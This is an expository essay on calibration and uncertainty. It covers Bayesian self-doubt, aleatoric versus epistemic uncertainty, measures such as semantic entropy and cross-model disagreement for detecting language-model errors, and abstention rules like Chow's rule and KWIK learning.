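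Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) uses such results to argue that Bayesianism requires arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). A Bayesian must give her own failure a probability of zero, even on problems where every possible Bayesian typically fails. She therefore can't think, as a reasonable person might, that her method is the best she can find but has some chance of failing forever.

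The charge depends on whether what is "typical" in this sense should affect what people believe. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's standard defeats itself because it requires extreme opinions. In the same game, the second player can add snowy days until the share of snow exceeds 90%, then dry days until it falls below 10%, and repeat this on every turn. The share of snowy days in a typical sequence therefore never settles down. Anyone who was sure of getting a typical sequence would have to be sure of this too, which is itself an extreme opinion.

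Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, replies by giving up countable additivity. Under this rule, if infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities can be listed one by one, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. The rule excludes a lottery in which every whole number has an equal chance, because the chances would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were above zero, but the total should be one. Some Bayesians think such a lottery makes sense and accept only the rule for finite sums. The theorems that guarantee convergence to the truth depend on the infinite version, so a Bayesian who rejects it may doubt, even strongly, that her opinions will converge to the truth.

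But Elga's reply applies only to the infinite future. Dawid's argument also gives a bound for a finite number of days, which requires only finite sums. A coherent forecaster must give a probability of at most 25/*n* to his average forecast over *n* days being 10 or more percentage points away from the actual share of rainy days. For 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the bound is 0.25%, so he must be at least 99.75% sure in advance that the gap will be less than 10 points.

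In *Edenic Orgulity* (2023), Belot concedes that Bayesians can meet his original challenge by changing their theory, for example as Elga suggests, and poses a new challenge. A gardener picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin's chance of heads is a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), and the other's is irrational. In the first game, players keep guessing the long-run share of heads, and win if their guesses converge to it. In the second, they keep guessing whether that share is rational. Winners get a piece of fruit, and losers suffer something very bad.

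The first game is safe because a player who always guesses the share of heads so far has no chance of losing, whatever the coin. No strategy for the second game is safe for every coin, since a finite number of tosses reveals little or nothing about whether the share is a rational number. Belot thinks a rational person may play the first game and refuse the second. A standard Bayesian plays both because she is certain she will win. According to Belot, she can't see that the second game is harder because she doesn't distinguish known chances from opinions she has supplied herself.

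### Calibration without knowledge

Nature won the snow game because it saw the forecast before choosing the weather. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that the forecaster can win if he picks his forecast partly at random and Nature has to choose the weather before seeing the number he draws. He can then be almost certain of getting as close to calibration as he likes, on any sequence of weather.

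He can do this by keeping a tally for each forecast he might give, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The tally is the number of snowy days on which he gave that forecast, minus the number the forecast implied. If he has said 40% on 100 days and it snowed on 50 of them, the tally for 40% is +10. If he has said 50% on 100 days and it snowed on 45, the tally for 50% is −5. When some tally is zero, he gives that forecast. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive tally and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair must exist, because the tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive.

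He then chooses between the two at random, favoring the one with the smaller error. In the example, he says 40% with a probability of one third and 50% with a probability of two thirds. Snow would make the tally for 40% worse and the tally for 50% better, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the expected effects on the squares of the tallies nearly cancel out whether or not it snows. The errors therefore stay small compared with the number of days, and a finer scale of forecasts makes them smaller.

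This forecaster knows no meteorology and never looks at the sky. Someone in a town where it snows on 30% of days could also be calibrated by saying 30% every morning. Good calibration alone is therefore no evidence that a forecaster can tell which days will be snowy. Both forecasters still need outside information. The first has to find out each day whether it snowed, and the second has to know how often it snows in the town.

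### The pilot short of oxygen

Unlike Dawid's ideal forecaster, who has already taken his record into account, most people form an opinion first and only later learn something that casts doubt on their judgement. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of a pilot who works out in flight that she has enough fuel to reach an airport 50 miles beyond her destination. She then sees that her altimeter reads 10,500 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, pilots risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement and that people rarely notice when it begins.

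The altimeter reading is evidence about how well she has judged her other evidence, not about how much fuel she has. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, and here it applies only to her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out, someone on the ground who had done the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to doubt the result.

The pilot could hold firm. If her arithmetic is right, her instruments do show that she has enough fuel, and the altitude doesn't change that. Some philosophers think she should then go on believing she has enough fuel, even while she doubts that her evidence supports it. But a pilot who had made a mistake because of hypoxia could feel just as sure. Sophie Horowitz adds that a pilot who held both attitudes would have to think she had reached the truth by luck. As in Roxanne's test, she could also count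 each of her confident conclusions as a success and, after enough flights, decide that altitude doesn't affect her.

Alternatively, a reasoner could defer to her expected reliability. Roger White discussed a rule in 2009 on which her confidence in a conclusion should match the probability she would have given, beforehand, to getting it right. Under this rule, if people in her condition get such calculations right 60% of the time, she should be 60% confident in her answer.

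Sliwa and Horowitz (2015) object that White's rule makes the quality of a person's reasoning irrelevant. Suppose Anton and Ana study the same evidence. Anton reasons correctly and concludes that a claim is true, while Ana makes a mistake and concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. White's rule tells Anton to be 60% confident that the claim is true and Ana to be 60% confident that it is false, as if they had reasoned equally well. Sliwa and Horowitz propose that both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence actually supports. This distinguishes Anton's correct reasoning from Ana's mistake, but Ana can't follow the advice. She thinks the evidence supports her own conclusion, and she can't tell from the 60% rate whether she is among the 40% who are wrong.

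### A doctor's record

Suppose a doctor is 90% confident that a patient has an embolism, a blocked blood vessel. He then checks his record and finds that he was right in only 60 of the 100 earlier cases when he was equally confident of such a diagnosis.

He may not be able to accept this without contradicting himself. If he knows that he is 90% confident, the laws of probability require him to give a 10% chance to "I am 90% confident of an embolism, and there isn't one". He can't raise that to 40% while staying 90% confident. But if he never admits that he may be this unreliable, he has no reason to lower his confidence.

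Roush avoids this by separating the doctor's confidence from the objective probability that he is right. Write *P* for his own probabilities, *PR* for objective ones, and *q* for "the patient has an embolism". A bar means "given that". Her rule is:

*P*(*q* | *P*(*q*) = *x* and *PR*(*q* | *P*(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

In words, if he has confidence *x*, and claims like this one have an objective probability *y* of being true when he has confidence *x*, he should change his confidence to *y*. The argument for the doctor runs as follows:

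1. He is 90% confident that the patient has an embolism.
2. When he is 90% confident of such a diagnosis, the objective probability that he is right is 60%.
3. So the objective probability that this patient has an embolism is 60%.
4. People's confidence should match what they take the objective probability to be. This is David Lewis's Principal Principle.
5. So he should be 60% confident.

Being 90% confident while believing that the objective probability is 60% violates the Principal Principle, but not the laws of probability. The doctor can therefore admit his unreliability and correct for it without ever being incoherent. Roush's rule requires that he not be both perfectly certain and perfectly accurate about his own degree of confidence. She doesn't consider this a great loss, because his beliefs are facts about the world, and he can be wrong about them as he can about any other fact.

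White's rule also gives 60% if the doctor considers only the cases in which he was 90% confident. The two rules differ when he uses a broader record. Suppose he was also 99% confident in another 100 cases and was right in 80 of them, so that his overall success rate is 70%:

| Rule | When he is 99% confident | When he is 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | 99% | 90% |
| Defer to the overall success rate | 70% | 70% |
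| Roush's rule | 80% | 60% |

Roush's rule uses the fact that the reasoner was more often right when he was more confident. His reading of the evidence still counts because it determines which part of his record applies. The rule can also raise his confidence, for example from 70% to 80% if he had been right in 80% of the cases in which he was 70% confident.

The correction can change what he should do. Under the earlier scoring rule, in which a wrong answer loses three points, a diagnosis with a 90% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points on average. With a 60% chance it is worth −0.6, so he should say he doesn't know and order another test.

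People seldom have such a clear record of their own judgements. For these cases, Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, takes a weighted average. Suppose the pilot was 99% sure about the fuel and that half of all people get hypoxia at her altitude. If her judgement is sound, she should stay at 99%. If it isn't, and she has no idea how far off she is or in which direction, Roush uses 50%, the midpoint of all the possibilities. The pilot's new confidence is

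0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%.

The second 0.5 makes sense only if she knows nothing else about the fuel. If the airport were 5,000 miles further away, she should be almost certain that she couldn't reach it, whatever the result of her calculation. Roush allows for this by replacing the 0.5 with a probability based on any other information.

The doctor might also wonder whether to doubt his corrected judgement, and then each further correction, without end. Roush answers that to check the first correction, he needs cases in which he started at 90% confidence and then corrected himself to 60%, rather than all cases in which he was 60% confident. There are fewer of these corrected cases, and a third check would need cases that had been through two corrections. He should stop when he runs out of data, which she suspects often happens after the first step.

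The doctor can apply the rule in his head, but he can't work out the 60% in step 2 that way. If he marked an old diagnosis correct whenever he still felt sure of it, his record would look nearly perfect and he would see no reason to correct anything. Somebody has to compare his diagnoses with evidence that doesn't depend on his opinion, such as scans or autopsies. Scans are sometimes wrong too, but they can reveal his mistakes, whereas Roxanne could never have found an error by checking her gauge against its own readings.

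## Measuring uncertainty and telling its kinds apart

A doctor who was 90% confident in each of 100 diagnoses but right in only 60 was clearly overconfident. Most records are harder to judge because they mix many levels of confidence. Researchers usually summarize them with the calibration error, the Brier score and the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

### Three measures of a record

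Here *c* is a system's confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

To find the calibration error, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. In each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, counting large groups for more:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

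The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

The Brier score is 0 for a system that is always certain and right, 1 for one that is always certain and wrong, and 0.25 for one that gives 50% every time.

The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination. It is the AUC from the radiology study, with right and wrong answers in place of healthy and sick patients. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. Then

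area = P(the right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(both have the same confidence).

Suppose systems A and B each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A gives 60% confidence every time. B gives 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Both have a calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores are

A: (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24

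B: (45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.15.

A's area is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. B's 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties, which count as half, so the area is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

Only B's confidence helps in deciding when to abstain. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. B answers the 50 questions on which it is confident and scores 45 − 15 = 30 points. A never reaches 75%, so it abstains on every question and scores zero. It would lose 60 points if it answered them all.

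Suppose system C gives the same answers as B, but with 99% confidence where B has 90%, and 90% where B has 30%. Its area is still 0.81, because the order of the answers hasn't changed. But its calibration error is 34.5 percentage points, its Brier score is 0.33, and under the same rule it would answer every question and lose 60 points. Anyone with C's record could correct this by reading 99% as 90% and 90% as 30%. Relabelling can't help A, because A gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence. Good calibration without discrimination is easy to get, and Foster and Vohra's forecaster achieved it without looking at current weather conditions.

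The calibration error also depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. A system that gives 65% where B gives 90%, and 55% where B gives 30%, is off by 25 points on every question. But if one group covers everything from 50% to 70%, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 60%, so the measured error is zero.

The area depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can also calculate it for scores that are not probabilities, such as how much a model's answers vary. This is why most comparisons of uncertainty measures for language models use it.

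### Two coins

None of these numbers indicates why a system is unsure. *Aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself and remains however much the system learns. *Epistemic* uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction.

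A forecaster has two coins. One is fair, and she knows it. The other is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, and she thinks both equally likely. She forecasts a 50% chance of heads for a single toss of either coin. Her uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, since studying the coin won't improve her forecast. Her uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic, since she could remove it by looking at one side.

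The forecasts differ once she considers two tosses of the same coin. The fair coin has a ½ × ½ = 25% chance of landing heads twice, while the trick coin has a 50% chance, because if it lands heads once it always will.

This difference measures the epistemic part. The variance of a single toss, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, is 0.25 for both coins. The epistemic share of it is

P(two heads) − P(heads)²,

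which is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the trick coin. A bent coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, with both equally likely, falls in between. It gives two heads with a probability of 31.25%, so the epistemic part is 0.0625 and the aleatoric part is 0.1875. The square root of 0.0625 is 0.25, which is how far her forecast of 50% is from the coin's real chance of heads.

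### Why one answer per question is not enough

If someone tosses 1,000 fair coins once each, about 500 will land heads. The same is true of 1,000 trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. A forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated in both cases, and no analysis of the results can show which kind of coin was tossed.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. A program estimates from an X-ray that a patient has a 50% chance of needing a cast. The image may be ambiguous, or it may show clearly to a doctor whether the patient needs a cast, even though the program can't tell. One doctor's label per image can't separate these possibilities, because half the labels are "cast" in both. If two doctors label each image independently, their labels form all four combinations equally often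 on ambiguous images, but always match on clear ones.

The second answer in each pair has to be new. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove that a model trained on pairs made by repeating a single answer can learn only the total uncertainty, not its two parts. For example, if someone writes down each toss of a fair coin twice, "two heads" appears half the time, just as it does for a trick coin. Foglia and colleagues also extend the method of paired answers to numerical predictions, and they point out that experimental scientists often repeat their measurements anyway.

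A student who doesn't know an answer can gain by peeking at a neighbour's paper, but an expert gains nothing. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to training models in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They trained a model to predict two independent answers to each question, letting it see the first before predicting the second. The more the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the less the model knew about the question.

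They tested this on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, by having models predict what share of people would choose each label. A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement among eight such networks implied an average squared error of 0.014, far below their actual error of 0.053. The best model trained on pairs predicted an error of 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. It was as accurate as the eight networks at naming the objects.

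The paired model learns to estimate how well it can predict the labels people give. If most of them make the same mistake about an image, a model that has learned to predict that mistake will show little epistemic uncertainty.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method to any number of answers per question. Their forecaster gives a mix of probabilities instead of a single one. For the fair coin it gives "certainly 50%", and for the trick coin "0% or 100%, equally likely". The forecaster has higher-order calibration if, among the cases that receive the same mix, the true probabilities occur in the proportions the mix gives. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those cases, though not necessarily for each one. With *k* independent answers per question, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, and two answers are enough if variance is the measure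 of uncertainty.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a more modest test: checking forecasts with the same average but different mixes separately. Suppose a forecaster gives every coin a 50% chance of heads, but calls some coins fair and an equal number tricks. If the coins she calls fair land heads 60% of the time and those she calls tricks land heads 40% of the time, her forecasts look perfect when checked together, and only the separate check reveals both errors.

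Some questions can never have a second independent answer. A patient either recovers from an operation or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the operation on the same patient under the same conditions. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this as a limit of the task. If a program can't distinguish two groups of patients and has only one outcome for each patient, it can't determine whether the outcomes were due to chance.

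### Where chance begins

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. It gives the example of a fair coin toss. A physicist who knew exactly how the coin left the thumb might be able to predict how it would land, in which case her uncertainty about the toss would be epistemic. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, similarly holds that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge.

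*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that "aleatoric" covers both randomness that a fundamental theory contains and variation that a particular model treats as noise. A richer model could explain the noise but not the fundamental randomness. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects more broadly that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two concepts, and don't all use them the same way.

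The objection is right, but the distinction is still useful as long as whoever draws it states what stays fixed. Paired answers show why. If the two tosses have only the coin in common, the fair coin's results are independent and count as chance. If the tosses also share exactly the same flick of the thumb, the results always match, and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic under the same calculation.

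Whether a chatbot's uncertainty is reducible also depends on whether it can ask the user questions. Suppose a user writes "When was that building constructed?" without naming the building. The chatbot could resolve the uncertainty by asking which building the user means, but not by knowing more about architecture.

### Four measures for language models

Developers rarely have paired answers for a language model. They rely instead on signals that they can get from a finished model.

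The measure of uncertainty that takes the least compute is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. If a model gives "It's" a probability of 30% and then "Paris" 90%, the reply "It's Paris" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. Researchers usually take the negative logarithm, and often average it over the words so that long answers don't look uncertain merely because they are long. But a probability can be low because the model doesn't know the answer, because it knows the answer but could phrase it in many ways, or because there are many right answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, point out that if a question has *N* equally good answers, even an ideal model can give each only a probability of 1/*N*. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, a good answer could have a probability of 5%.

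Another way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask for its confidence. The model can give a percentage, or researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". This avoids the problem of phrasing, but a model that has learned a falsehood may also report high confidence in it.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. In its simplest form, it takes three steps:

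1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group. Usually a second program checks whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Calculate −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

Ten differently worded replies that all name Paris form one group, so the entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which form three groups of one. The entropy is then log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms, the maximum for three answers.

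Semantic entropy targets only some of the errors that language models make. OATML, the Oxford group that developed it, complains in its post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that people now call almost every kind of error a hallucination, though the causes may differ. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the developers, warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch mistakes a model makes consistently.

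### The same mistake every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious this gap is. They took a model's preferred answer to each question and 15 further samples. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several measures could separate right answers from errors of this kind, and from errors that varied. The areas under the ROC curve for four models on two sets of questions were:

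| Measure | Errors that vary | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three at detecting errors that vary between samples and the worst at detecting repeated ones. It often does worse than chance on repeated errors because they have no spread, while right answers sometimes vary a little. Anyone who trusted the most consistent answers would therefore be choosing these errors.

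Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary became much rarer as size increased, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the errors as models grew. These models are now old, and Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, though they suggest common misconceptions in the training text.

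*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a related pattern in a medical case study. It measured whether models apply a concept consistently across related requests, such as producing an example and judging one. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on standard tests.

### Asking other models

A model that repeats a mistake may still disagree with other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use a program that rates how similar two answers are in meaning, and calculate

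disagreement = (average similarity among the model's own answers) − (average similarity between its answers and other models' answers).

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the average similarity among its own answers is 1. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to that answer, the disagreement is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, even though the model's own answers don't vary. Hamidieh and colleagues add this disagreement to the variation in the model's own answers to get the total uncertainty.

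They call the variation within one model aleatoric and the disagreement between models epistemic. These names can be misleading. Kalai's birthday is a fixed date, and DeepSeek-V3's answers about it varied because the model didn't know it. That variation is aleatoric only in the sense that it remains once one has chosen that model.

The total worked better than a model's own variation in most tests. Hamidieh and colleagues gave both methods ten answers, using two from each of five small models for the total and all ten from one model for its own variation. The average area under the curve was higher with the total on all ten tasks, and the largest gain, 0.15, was on questions that require combining several documents. When the models abstained on the 20% of those questions with the highest total, they got 69.2% of the rest right, compared with 66.2% when they used their own variation. On a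 set of hard factual questions, the area rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58, not far above chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The method requires access to several comparable models. Hamidieh said in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies had worked better than more complicated schemes. The method worked least well on tasks such as summarising, where two good answers can differ a lot.

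Disagreement between models also fails to reveal errors that the models share. Tan and colleagues found few such errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake in every sample, Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same mistake as consistently on only 9.6%. But that is a strict count for two older models. The errors of leading models in 2026 were strongly correlated, so disagreement may reveal less about the models people now use.

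### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of these measures use trivia questions with one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why the measures work on such questions. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, the right one gets at most 25%, so a wide spread guarantees that the model is badly informed. A narrow spread doesn't guarantee that the model is well informed, because it can put all its probability on a wrong answer, but a model that does well on average can't do this often.

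The argument fails when a question has several right answers. Asked for one part of the "fire triangle", a model that gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of about a third each has a wide spread, even though it has identified all the right answers. The same spread over three dates for someone's birthday reflects a lack of knowledge. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula using only the model's probabilities can distinguish the two cases. Comparing models doesn't solve the problem either. If one model puts all its probability on heat, another on fuel and a third on oxygen, they disagree as much as three models can, even though their answers together are complete and correct.

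To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed to know how often each right answer "should" occur. They counted how often Wikipedia mentions it in connection with the question. For one princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They defined epistemic uncertainty as

Σ *t* log(*t* / *m*),

where *t* is an answer's share in Wikipedia and *m* is the probability the model gives it. With only one right answer, this reduces to −log *m*, the same quantity as the loss in pretraining.

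They then calculated how often each measure correctly identified which of two questions a model had more epistemic uncertainty about. Chance is 0.5. The ranges cover six models, except that the last row compares groups of three:

| Measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA (often several) | AmbigQA (often several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
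| Disagreement between models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did little better on the ambiguous questions, scoring 0.56 to 0.65. On the most ambiguous ones, many measures were reversed, so a wide spread was a sign of knowledge.

The definition makes this result look somewhat worse than it is for someone who only wants a right answer. A model that gives Elsa 99% and Anna 1% has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.9 on this scale, even though both answers about *Frozen* are right. That is higher than for a model that gives 50% to the only right answer to another question. The experiment tests whether the measures show how well a model knows the full range of answers and their proportions in Wikipedia, which is a stricter demand than getting the next answer right.

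Goloburda and colleagues scored the answers themselves. They built 539 sets of three questions on the same subject, and people checked all 1,617 questions. One question in each set has a single answer, for example which club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup (Juventus). Another accepts any of several answers, for example naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out something essential, such as which three tournaments the asker means, so the only correct response is to ask for the missing information or decline to answer.

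The three models they tested got 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions right and 71% to 77% of those with several answers. On the incomplete questions, they usually picked an interpretation and answered as if nothing were missing. Every kind of measure tracked correctness best on single-answer questions, and no measure was best throughout:

- On single-answer questions, combinations of word probability and agreement between samples did best.
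- On questions with several answers, word probability could beat agreement, because good answers differ from each other as much as bad ones do.
- When the set included incomplete questions, stated confidence did well, especially in the larger models. It came first of all the methods for the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters.

Stated confidence worked well on incomplete questions even though the models almost never asked for the missing information before answering. Their confidence apparently reflected some sign that something was wrong.

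A developer also can't tell from a single uncertainty score what the model should do, because three different situations may produce the same spread in its answers. A model that lacks knowledge should look the answer up or abstain, a model with several good answers can give any of them, and a model given an incomplete question should ask for the missing information.

Training on paired answers could separate at least the first two cases. Johnson and colleagues compare the probability a model gives to an answer with the probability it gives after learning that an expert gave the same answer:

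epistemic confidence = P(answer) / P(answer, having seen an expert give it).

If a model hasn't learned someone's birthday, it gives each date a probability of about 1/365, which rises to nearly 1 for a date that an expert has named. The ratio of the first probability to the second is therefore close to zero. A model that has learned about deserts might give "camel" a probability of 20% when asked for a desert animal, and still 20% after one expert has said "camel", because the next expert may well choose another animal. The ratio is then 1. There is no expert when the model is in use, so the program presents the model's own answer as if it came from one. If the model is calibrated on pairs of expert answers, the share of its answers that no expert would ever give is at most 1 minus the average ratio.

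Johnson and colleagues tried this on a small language model with 19 million parameters. They trained it on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number", with early digits appearing more often than later ones. The model then produced 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually just under the predicted limit, and the ratio identified false statements at least as well as word probability or grouping by meaning did. But for a few garbled statements the ratio was above 10,000, although it can't exceed 1 in a calibrated model.

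To train a chatbot this way, developers would need many questions that each have two independent answers. Ordinary text seldom provides these. Web pages that copy a fact from each other would not count, because their answers are not independent.

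## When a learner can be guaranteed to say "I don't know"

A system that can measure its confidence still needs a rule for when to abstain. The best rule depends on how harmful an error would be.

### Chow's rule

In the scoring rule used so far, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. If a wrong answer loses *L* points instead, the error penalty, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth, on average,

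*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*.

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in pattern recognition. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 99 gives 99%. With no penalty, as in many tests of language models, any guess that might be right is worth making.

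The rule works only as well as the confidence it uses. With a penalty of 3, an answer earns 4(*p* − 0.75) points on average, where *p* is its real chance of being right. A system that is 99% confident when its real chance is 80% loses nothing by its overconfidence, because it should answer either way. The overconfident doctor, who was right only 60% of the time, loses points by answering. Underconfidence can also lower the score. A system that is 70% confident when its real chance is 90% abstains and gives up 0.6 points on average.

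When the penalty for a wrong answer is high, a system needs a very accurate estimate of its chance of being right. With a penalty of 99 points, a system whose real chance of being right is 98% should abstain, because it would lose one point per answer on average. But such a system has a 13% chance of getting 100 answers in a row right, so even a perfect record on 100 checked answers would not settle whether it should answer.

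A threshold also achieves little if confidence is hardly higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studied language models placing pieces in a task shared with a partner. Flagging every move with above-median uncertainty would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones, while flagging half the moves at random would have caught about half of each.

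### Learners that know what they know

Chow's rule maximises the average score and allows errors along the way. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard, usually called KWIK. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses. An opponent chooses which one is true, then picks questions to try to make the learner fail. The learner must answer each question accurately or say "I don't know", and one inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. After each "I don't know", the learner sees the right answer or a noisy observation of it. It may abstain only a limited number of times. Where chance is involved, the learner is allowed to fail with a small probability set in advance.

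If there are finitely many hypotheses and no noise, a simple algorithm meets this standard:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits the answers seen so far.
2. If they all give the same answer to the new question, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, say "I don't know", find out the right answer, and discard the hypotheses that got it wrong.

Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, and the true one always survives. A learner that starts with |*H*| hypotheses therefore abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times.

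Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether there will be a fight. Suppose the regulars are Dan, Eve and Flo, which gives six hypotheses about who starts fights and who is the peacemaker. On the first night Dan comes alone. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner abstains, and there is a fight. Dan must be the one who starts fights, which leaves two hypotheses about the peacemaker. On the second night Eve and Flo come without Dan. Both hypotheses predict a quiet night, so the learner predicts one without knowing who the peacemaker is. It has to abstain again when Dan comes with Eve, but once it sees the outcome, it knows who the peacemaker is. With 20 regulars there are 380 hypotheses, so the learner would abstain at most 379 times, though the regulars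 can form more than a million different groups.

The guarantee fails if the truth is not among the hypotheses. Suppose Eve starts fights too and nobody keeps the peace. On the second night, both remaining hypotheses predict no fight, so the learner confidently gives a wrong answer. The limit on abstentions still applies, so the learner must eventually stop saying "I don't know" whether or not its answers are right.

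Li and colleagues developed the framework for programs that learn by exploring. In another of their examples, a program repeatedly chooses among three routes. The cost of each stretch of road depends on three known features, but the program doesn't know how much each feature adds. The program first takes a route that costs 13. If it then picks plausible values that fit the costs it has observed, it may estimate the cheapest route at 14 when the true cost is 12, and never try it. A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from those it has observed. The cost of one stretch of the cheapest route doesn't, so the learner tries that route and discovers that it is better. If the observed costs are exact, such a learner says "I don't know" at most once for each feature.

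Noise makes a learner abstain much more often. The learner in the paper says "I don't know" for 738 tosses before estimating a bent coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points, with at most a 5% risk of failure.

These conditions can hold for a program with a few unknown quantities to learn, but not for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Nobody can list every way the world might be, and nobody tells the chatbot the right answer each time it abstains.

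### The price of never being wrong

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 parcels contains contraband, and a learner must classify each parcel as it arrives. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can say "no" until it is wrong, and so makes only one. A learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every parcel until it knows which one contains the contraband. If the contraband comes last, this learner abstains 999 times. With *n* parcels, it may abstain up to *n* − 1 times.

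Under the scoring rule above, an abstention loses the one point a right answer would have earned, while a mistake loses 1 + *L*. Avoiding the single mistake is worth 999 abstentions only if the penalty is above 998. A penalty that high may be reasonable if the parcel contains a bomb, but not if it contains untaxed cigarettes.

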